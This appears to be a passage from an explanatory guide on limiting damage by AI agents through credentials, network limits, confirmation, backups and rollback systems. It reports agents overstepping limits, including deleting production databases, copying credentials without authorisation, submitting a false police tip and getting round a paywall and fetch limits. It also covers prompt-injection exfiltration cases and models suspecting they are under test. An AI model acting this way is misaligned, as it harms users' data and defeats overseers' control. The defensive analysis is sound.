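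Pogorelec also reports that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, and that Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. The rate on a home computer could therefore be higher. Ana can't do much about that, but she can unmount any folder left over from last month's project and delete any password file she copied into the guest to save time. An agent can use either more easily than any bug in the hypervisor.

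## Damage beyond the virtual machine: accounts, credentials and the network

A virtual machine can keep an agent away from every file on Ana's disk, but her email is on her provider's servers. An agent with access to her account can delete or send messages even from inside the virtual machine.

### The same request from inside a guest

Suppose Ana creates a guest with no mounted folders and signs the agent in to her mail account. This leaves a token in the guest, a stored credential that lets a program act in the account without her password. She asks the agent to clear out old newsletters, and it wrongly includes a message from her landlord:

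1. A program in the guest sends the mail provider a request to delete message 4821, with the token attached.
2. The hypervisor passes the request on to the network, because Ana lets the guest go online.
3. The provider's server checks that the token is valid and that it covers deletion.
4. The server deletes the message, which then disappears from Ana's phone and laptop too.

An agent running directly on the Mac would have sent the same request, with the same result. Deleting the guest doesn't restore the message. Ana may still find it in the provider's trash folder, where many services keep deleted mail for a few weeks. If the agent had sent the landlord her angry first draft, she would have no way to retrieve it.

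### A live database and borrowed credentials

Bruno Lemos lost his production database, the one his live service used, through a connection of this kind. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1672*, he asked GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 for seed data, meaning sample records for testing on his own computer. The agent also ran the project's tests, and the clean-up that followed included this command:

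`TRUNCATE TABLE users CASCADE`

`TRUNCATE` removes every row from a table, and adding `CASCADE` also empties any table that refers to it, such as a list of each user's orders. Test programs often empty tables this way so that the next test starts without leftover data. But the project's test settings contained the address of the live database, which was hosted on the cloud service Neon. In a screenshot that eWeek describes, the model wrote that it "mistakenly ran destructive integration tests".

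A virtual machine would not have protected the database if the project's settings had been inside it. The fault was partly in the settings, because a person who ran the tests would also have emptied the database. The database could have rejected the command if the account in those settings had lacked permission to empty tables.

An agent can destroy more with a single request if its credential has broad permissions. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* describes an accident in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the production database and all its volume-level backups with one request. PocketOS's customers had to reconstruct months of bookings by hand. The founder, Jer Crane, blamed the design of the cloud service and the handling of credentials as well as the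 AI tools.

An agent may also use credentials that nobody gave it. In a case from the GPT-5.6 system card, a user had asked Sol to keep a job running on a remote computer, but the job couldn't read its files in cloud storage. Sol searched hidden folders for saved credentials, copied a file of access tokens and two other cache files to the remote machine, and restarted the job. OpenAI counts this as use beyond what the user had authorised. It also left a copy of the tokens on the remote machine, where the user might not think to look for them.

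If Ana gives an agent a narrow token but leaves a broader one in the same virtual machine, the agent can do as much damage as the broader token allows.

### Websites where the agent has no account

Some actions on the internet need no credential. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude models acting on real websites in ways the company had not intended.

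In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not using forms. On 18 July the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip. The tip claimed to recall someone "matching the description", although the site gave no description of the killer.

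The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator received it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. Because the form was open to the public, an agent in a virtual machine with no passwords could have sent the same tip.

Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that in a separate case a Claude model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before doing so. During a statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 obtained a token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to query data without paying the agency's fee. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* appears to describe the same case. The data were total vote counts, and Claude did not read or change any voter's registration record.

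Anthropic calls most of these actions "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. The company considers the real-world impact minimal, but it has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

Anthropic also built a tool to block these actions. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, asks whether it will keep working. In Anthropic's tests, the tool blocked every case in the report, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the result is weak evidence that it would block new ones.

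### Prompt injection

An agent with access to accounts can also do damage on someone else's behalf, through prompt injection. Such attacks are possible because the model receives Ana's request, the web pages it opens and the emails it reads as one long text. *Why AI agents need an iron curtain*, an article from the security company Kaspersky, attributes the problem to language models' inability to distinguish data from instructions. If a stranger's email asks the agent to forward Ana's latest bank statement, the agent may treat the request as part of its task.

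The misuse is hard to spot afterwards, Microsoft warns, because the agent uses valid tokens and its actions resemble ordinary automation.

In Willison (2026), in *15th July 2026*, the term "lethal trifecta" refers to the combination of private data, hostile text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three makes theft much harder:

- An agent without private data could still send spam for an attacker, but it has nothing of Ana's to reveal.
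- An agent that can't send data out may give Ana a false answer, but her bank statement stays where it is.
- An agent that reads only what Ana has written gives a stranger no way to instruct it, though it can still send the statement to the wrong person by mistake.

An ordinary email token provides all three, because the inbox contains private letters and text from strangers, and the same account can send mail. An agent without permission to send mail can still leak data if it can browse the web, because opening a page sends a request to whoever runs the site. An attacker who only wants to delete Ana's mail needs even less, because no data has to come back.

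Developers train models to resist these attacks, with uneven results. Anthropic reports that about 0.1% of single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, rising to 5–6% when an attacker could adapt over 100 attempts. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored a perfect 1.000 against known attacks through connectors, which link a model to services such as email, and 0.910 against stronger attacks through search and function calls. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, 9% of the stronger attacks succeeded.

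Suppose Ana's agent opens ten pages a year that contain an attack. The chance that at least one attack works is about 1% if each has a 0.1% chance of success, and 61% if each has a 9% chance. The tests used different attacks, so the figures can't be used to rank the two models, both of which now have successors. But they show how much the risk depends on the attacker's skill, which Ana can't control.

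### Data that leaves through a permitted path

Anthropic describes two cases in which data left by a route that its controls allowed.

In the first, an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude instructions that looked like routine work but included sending stored credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. Because the instructions came from the user, a safeguard that compares actions with the user's wishes would have found nothing unusual. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the environment would have worked, by blocking the outgoing connection and keeping the credentials out of Claude's reach.

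An outside party reported the second case, which involved Claude Cowork. Cowork's network filter let the agent connect only to approved destinations. These included Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs in order to work, but customers can also store files there. Hidden instructions in a document led Claude to upload a user's files to an attacker's account on that service, and the filter allowed the upload because the destination was approved.

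Anthropic had thought of its list of approved destinations as a filter on where data could go. It now thinks of each entry as a "capability grant", which makes every function available at that destination part of what the agent can do. The same applies to everyday services:

| Destination | Why Ana allows it | What else the agent may be able to do there |
|---|---|---|
| Her mail provider | To find a booking | Send, forward or delete mail |
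| A code-hosting site | To download a library | Publish her unfinished project |
| Her cloud storage | To save a report | Share a private folder with a stranger |

Anthropic fixed the Cowork problem with a program that forwards requests to Anthropic's service only if they carry that session's own token. Such a check depends on how the service works, so a filter for Ana's mail provider would need different rules.

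### Separate accounts and narrower tokens

Ana can give the agent its own account and share only what it needs, perhaps her calendar and one folder of receipts. The agent can't delete her old letters, and any mail it sends comes from its own address. It can still damage whatever she lets it edit. Anthropic considers it an open question whether agents should have their own identities or inherit their users' permissions, and suggests the answer may be a blend of the two.

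Read-only access stops the agent from changing or deleting anything in an account. Anthropic notes that companies can use an agent with read-only access to a database far more broadly than one that writes to a live system. Read-only access to the live database would have prevented Lemos's loss, though his tests would then have needed a separate database to write to. Read-only access doesn't keep data secret, because an agent that can read the data may be able to send it elsewhere.

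A token can give access to only part of an account. Nagashima recommends GitHub tokens that cover only one project's repositories, allow only the necessary actions and expire. But Ana can restrict a token only as far as the service allows. Gmail has separate permissions for reading mail and for full control, but its permission to write drafts has also covered sending them, so an agent that should only prepare replies could send them too.

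Short-lived access tokens mainly limit the damage from theft, because a stolen token soon stops working. They protect less against an agent's fast mistakes, because an agent that deletes ten messages a second can delete 6,000 in ten minutes, before even a very short-lived token expires. The virtual machine may also hold a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens when the old ones expire.

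Nagashima warns that deleting a virtual machine does not revoke tokens stolen from it. If Ana suspects a theft, she has to revoke them herself from a computer she trusts.

### Credentials that stay outside the guest

A credential broker is a program outside the virtual machine that holds the real token. The agent sends its request to the broker without a credential, and the broker adds the token and forwards the request to the service. The agent can use the account but can't print the token in a log or copy it to another machine, as Sol did with the cached credentials. Docker Sandboxes, for example, controls credentials from the host.

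A broker that only adds tokens to requests protects the token but not the account. If the agent asks to delete message 4821, the broker will add the token and forward the request. To prevent the deletion, the broker has to check what each request would do.

IronCurtain, an open-source prototype by the security researcher Niels Provos, adds such a check. It runs the agent in a virtual machine and checks the agent's requests to email, messaging and other outside services against a security policy. According to Kaspersky, the user writes the rules in plain English and an AI model turns them into a formal policy. In ambiguous situations, the system is meant to ask the user and add the answer to the rules.

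Suppose Ana writes, "Read my mail and reply to people I know, but never delete anything." A correct policy would stop the agent from deleting a message, even if the agent was sure it was a newsletter. It would also block a reply to a stranger, or at least ask her first. But it would let the agent send her tax return to her cousin, because her instruction doesn't limit what a reply can contain.

The agent can't lose these rules when it summarises a long conversation, as Summer Yue's agent apparently lost hers. But the model that translates them into a policy may make mistakes. If it didn't count moving mail to the trash as deleting, the policy would always allow the agent to empty the inbox that way. Ana could look for such errors by trying a few forbidden actions on a test account.

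Kaspersky considers the accuracy of this translation a major open question and doubts that the design can reliably stop prompt injection. IronCurtain also takes a lot of computing power and engineering skill to run. Nobody has yet shown how well it works in practice, so for now Ana would be better off using the permission settings her services already offer.

### Limits on the network and on spending

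Egress control limits where the agent's environment can send data. If Lemos's agent had been unable to connect to Neon, its clean-up would have failed with an error. An agent that could connect only to Ana's mail provider and its model's servers couldn't submit a tip to the Philadelphia police website.

Network limits have to be set outside the guest to withstand an agent with full control of it. KVM-Agent's guest firewall blocks connections to local devices by default, but Nagashima points out that an agent with administrator rights in the guest can switch it off. The agent can't change a rule on the host in the same way. KVM-Agent leaves the internet open by default so that agents can download software and data, and users who want stricter host rules have to add them themselves.

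Even a filter outside the guest usually sees only the destination, because encryption hides the rest of the request. It can therefore block or allow the mail provider, but it can't allow reading mail while blocking deletion. An agent may also find an indirect route around a filter. Anthropic's October report includes cases in which Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

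Spending needs its own limit, because an agent can run up a bill through a service it is supposed to use. Suppose an agent starts a cloud job at midnight that costs $4 a minute and leaves it running for eight hours. The bill comes to $1,920. A budget alert set at $50 would go out within 13 minutes, but the job would keep running while the user slept, whereas a hard cap would stop it automatically.

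Nagashima recommends either a subscription that can't incur extra charges or a spending cap that the provider enforces, and notes that enforcement varies between products. The agent's credentials must not allow it to raise the cap. A cap limits only the amount spent, so a $200 cap still lets the agent buy a $180 train ticket for the wrong day.

### Confirmation, and what each control costs

Kaspersky advises users to personally confirm important actions such as sending email, deleting data and making payments. OpenAI's confirmation policy is part of its models' standing instructions, so the user gets to confirm an action only if the model prompts for it. A broker or the agent program can enforce confirmation more firmly by holding back the agent's request until Ana answers.

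People approve nearly all the commands that coding agents show them, and they could start approving emails out of habit too. But Ana can judge "Send your 2025 tax return to Mark Hill?" more easily than a line of shell code, as long as the program shows the real recipient and attachment rather than the agent's description of them.

Every control also takes away something that made the assistant worth having:

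| Control on Ana's email | What the agent can still do | What Ana gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Misuse anything she forwards or shares | Help with the rest of her inbox |
| Read-only token | Read private mail and perhaps leak it | Automatic filing and replies |
| Token that expires after an hour | Do damage within the hour | Unattended jobs that take longer |
| Broker that only adds the token | Anything the token allows | Time to set up the broker |
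| Connections to the mail provider only | Send or delete mail | Web searches and bookings |
| Confirmation before sending or deleting | Whatever she approves by mistake | Replies while she is asleep |

Whether a read-only token is enough depends on the job. It barely limits an assistant that summarises the morning's mail, but an assistant that has to clear out 10,000 newsletters can't do its work with one. Confirming actions takes Ana much less time if she does it only for those that affect other people or can't be undone. If her agent sends five messages a day and she spends ten seconds checking each, the checks take 50 seconds a day.

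## Backups, snapshots and other ways to undo damage

Sandboxes and virtual machines make it less likely that an agent will destroy Ana's files. If it destroys them anyway, a backup limits her loss to the work done since the last copy that the agent couldn't reach. The time of that copy is her recovery point.

Many people don't have a backup. In the public reports of file misuse that Zhong and colleagues studied, 23% of cases with a known outcome ended in total loss and 17% in partial loss. Recovery was easy in 31%, for instance through git, and took substantial effort in 29%. People are more likely to report a disaster than a quick recovery, so permanent losses are probably rarer than this in practice.

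### A deletion at 5 p.m.

Suppose Ana has been working since 9 a.m. when the agent deletes her home directory at 5 p.m. If her only backup runs at midnight, she loses eight hours of work. If her computer also takes a snapshot (a saved state of the disk) at half past every hour, she can restore the one from 4:30 and lose only 30 minutes of work.

These figures assume that the copies survived and were complete:

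| Ana's copies | Last good copy out of the agent's reach | Work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nightly backup | Midnight | 8 hours |
| Nightly backup and hourly snapshots | 4:30 p.m. | 30 minutes |
| The same, but the agent deletes the snapshots | Midnight | 8 hours |
| Nightly backup that stopped working two weeks ago | Two weeks ago | About 80 hours |
| One backup disk, which the agent also erases | None | Everything |

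Copying 500 GB of files back from a backup takes about 83 minutes if the disk reads 100 MB a second, and about 11 hours over a 100-megabit internet connection.

### Trash folders and cloud sync

The Trash holds only files that a program moves there, and `rm` deletes files without doing so. Ana can ask the agent to move files to the Trash, but a script that the agent runs may still delete them outright. The Trash also doesn't keep the old version of a file that the agent overwrites. This is a large gap because overwriting and other writes made up 44% of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified, and deletions made up 39%.

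Cloud sync can copy a deletion to Ana's other devices. Many services keep deleted files and earlier versions for a limited period, often about a month, and Ana can restore them from the website. An agent logged in to the same account may be able to delete those saved copies too.

### What git saves

Git stores a project's history as commits, which are states that the user or the agent saves on purpose. If Ana last committed at noon, git can't restore what she wrote between then and 5 p.m. Git also leaves out any file she has set it to ignore. Zhong and colleagues point out that these are often the large or sensitive files, so a folder of measurements like `tmp_data` might never have been in the history.

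Git keeps the history in an ordinary folder called `.git` inside the project, where an agent can delete or overwrite it. In September's accident with the Windows junctions, the developer lost the local history along with the live files. SC Media UK reports that people on Reddit criticised the lack of a remote backup. Running `git push` copies commits to a server, and a deletion on the laptop doesn't affect that copy. But an agent with permission to push may be able to overwrite the server's history with a force-push, unless Ana has set the server to refuse force-pushes.

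### Snapshots of a disk or a virtual machine

Some file systems, including ZFS and Btrfs on Linux and APFS on the Mac, can take a snapshot almost instantly because they don't copy the files. The snapshot records where each file's contents are on the disk. When a program later changes a file, the file system writes the new contents elsewhere and keeps the old ones. If the agent runs `rm -rf "$HOME"`, the files disappear from the home directory, but the snapshot still points to their contents. Deleting the snapshot takes a separate command, which often requires administrator rights.

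A snapshot on the same disk as the original files is no help if the disk fails or someone steals the laptop. It may also be short-lived. Apple's backup program, Time Machine, keeps hourly snapshots on the Mac's own disk for only about a day.

Restoring a snapshot can erase work saved after it was taken. Suppose Ana notices the 5 p.m. deletion at 6 p.m., after writing a letter and saving it on the same disk. Returning the whole disk to its 4:30 state would erase the letter. Zhong and colleagues list this as a weakness of whole-disk rollback. Ana can avoid it by copying only the missing files out of the snapshot.

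A hypervisor can take snapshots of a guest and store them on the host, where an agent can't delete them even with administrator rights in the guest. Ana could take one before a risky installation and return to it if the guest breaks. But the snapshot covers only the guest's own disk, so restoring it won't bring back files that the agent deleted from a folder mounted from the host.

### Backups that the agent can't change

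An agent can reach a backup disk while it is plugged in, but an unplugged disk doesn't receive new backups. Ana could alternate between two disks, swapping them every Friday and keeping the unplugged one in a drawer. If the agent erased both the laptop and the connected disk, she would lose at most about a week's work.

The user can set up backups that an agent on the laptop cannot delete. A second computer can log in to the laptop and collect the files, so the laptop holds no password for the backup. Some storage services lock each saved version for a fixed period, during which nobody using the account can delete it. The agent could still damage a file before the next backup, which would then copy the damaged file, so these systems have to keep several older versions.

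It is safer not to leave the backup to the agent. In August, Claude Opus 5 deleted the profile folder of a developer who had asked it to make a backup.

Backups also fail when no agent is involved. The broadcaster TV4 investigated the deletion of the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige* and blamed human error, with no AI involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4's programme director said that a backup had failed. The Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* had reported in October 2026 that a production company let an AI agent into a server, where it deleted the season.

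Who deleted the season is disputed, so the case is poor evidence about agents, but whoever did it, the work was lost because the backup failed. The raw footage survived, so the recovery point was the moment before editing began. Editors had to recut the whole season, as Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* reports, and the premiere moved from November to 2027. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) cites *Aftonbladet*'s estimate that hundreds of days of work were lost. Ana can check whether her backup works by restoring a few files from it every month.

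### Undo commands in agent programs

Many agent programs have an undo command, but it may not cover everything the agent did. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes two layers of undo in an agent called OpenDev. The first is a log of the changes the agent makes with its own file tools, including each file's earlier contents. This log misses deletions by `rm`, which go through the shell, so OpenDev also keeps a hidden git repository with a snapshot for each step. By default this repository is in the user's home directory, so a command that deleted the whole home directory would delete the snapshots too.

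*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) collected 128 public reports of people relying on recovery features, from undo commands to logs, in 38 agent programs. The run recovered fully in 19 reports, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10. Undo and rollback led to a full recovery in only one of 15 reports. One user of the coding agent Aider ran `/undo` to remove a bad edit and also lost their own uncommitted work. In another program, Kilo Code, the revert command undid the main agent's edits but left those of its sub-agents.

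Most of the reports come from GitHub's issue pages, where people write when something breaks, so these numbers don't measure how often the command fails. The reports do show what can go wrong, and a user can check for both faults on a test project before relying on the command.

### Changes that wait for a decision

An undo command has to repair the real files after the agent has changed them. Staging puts the agent's changes in a separate layer and leaves the real files unchanged until the user accepts the result. Stanford's jai does this for most of the home directory but not for the working folder.

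YoloFS, the Linux file system that Zhong and colleagues built, covers both. Suppose the agent runs a script that deletes the folder `src`:

1. YoloFS records that `src` is gone but leaves the real folder in place. The agent's later commands run as if it had been deleted.
2. After the command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent a list of the files that changed.
3. If the agent sees that the deletion was a mistake, it can return to the previous snapshot and try something else.
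4. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and either commits them to the real disk or discards them. The agent can't make that choice.

Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job. In one of them, a script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which Claude Code took for normal behaviour. The user could still have rejected the changes, because they were only staged.

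YoloFS read and wrote a large file at within about 2% of normal speed. Committing more than 100,000 changed files took an extra 3.5 seconds. A person couldn't check a list that long, though, and might approve it as automatically as people approve commands.

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks of the same kind from 13 of the original YoloFS test projects and used a different model as the agent. With YoloFS, the agent went back to an earlier snapshot in 66 runs, but 35.3% of the tasks still ended with damage it had failed to repair, measured before any review by a user.

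The Caper system uses a second model to check for damage instead of relying on the agent to notice it. Caper takes a snapshot of a container, runs the agent's command there with the network off, and gives the second model a short report of what the command did. If that model rejects the command, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason. With Caper, only 7.8% of the tasks ended in damage.

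The report of real effects also reduced false alarms. Each dangerous task had a harmless version with the same request and command. The reviewing model blocked 61.8% of these harmless versions without the report and 1.0% with it. A reviewer that sees only `make clean` has to guess what the project's clean-up script deletes, while Caper gives its reviewer a list.

Two other research systems make a whole task reversible. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) copies the workspace before a risky step and restores the copy if the step fails. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back both file changes and outgoing messages until it has checked the whole task.

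| System | Result in its makers' tests | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| YoloFS | Agent reversed hidden damage in 8 of 11 tasks | File access at nearly normal speed |
| Caper | 7.8% of 102 dangerous tasks ended in damage | 0.5 s per allowed command and 1.5 s per blocked one, plus about 3 s for the review |
| *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing* | Restored the workspace after 20 of 20 failures | 1.82 s for a 250 MB project |
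| Cordon | Stopped 45 of 45 risky tasks before they took effect | 4.17 ms for a typical rollback |

The tests differ too much to rank the systems, and some were small. A system that succeeded in all 20 of its attempts could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

The delays would be tolerable for most work. At about 3.7 seconds each, 500 allowed commands in a day would delay the agent by roughly half an hour, without making Ana wait. Copying the workspace takes longer as the project grows. If the time rises in proportion to size, a 50 GB folder of video would take about six minutes per copy.

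### What no copy brings back

All of these methods can restore files on Ana's disk, but they can't undo a message the agent has sent, a bill it has paid or a private document it has uploaded. In another of Wu and colleagues' tests, harm occurred in 21.2% of tasks with YoloFS and 19.7% with no approval system. They say YoloFS didn't reduce harm in this test because nobody can recall a credential once the agent has sent it.

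An outbox like Cordon's holds emails until the end of the task, so if Ana's agent writes five, she can still remove the one that quotes her bank balance. Once the emails are sent, Cordon can't roll them back either.

After that, the only remedy is compensation, a second action that offsets the first. Ana can cancel a mistaken train booking, perhaps for a fee, or send an apology. Three of the research systems Hapuarachchi examined had tested automatic compensation. None of the 38 agent programs in use offered it for an agent's outside actions, so Ana would have to do it herself.

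A program could also ask for approval only when an action would be hard to reverse. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' tools into five classes by how easily their actions can be reversed. A tool's class can depend on the details of the request and on whether the program saved the earlier state. In recorded agent runs, a check based on these classes paused the harmful action for approval in all 29 of the successful attacks they could trace, while a simpler rule that separated reading from writing did so in 18. The class-based check added only nine requests for approval across 1,209 harmless runs. With such a check, Ana's agent would ask before sending her tax return but not before editing a file she can restore.

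Backups can also expire before the user notices the damage. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell, 10% of users noticed the harm only later, and in 68% the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. Suppose the agent replaces some real figures in Ana's accounts with invented ones on 1 March, and she notices on 15 April. If her backup keeps versions for 30 days, every copy she has contains the invented figures. If she had also kept a copy from the end of each month for a year, she could restore the February version.
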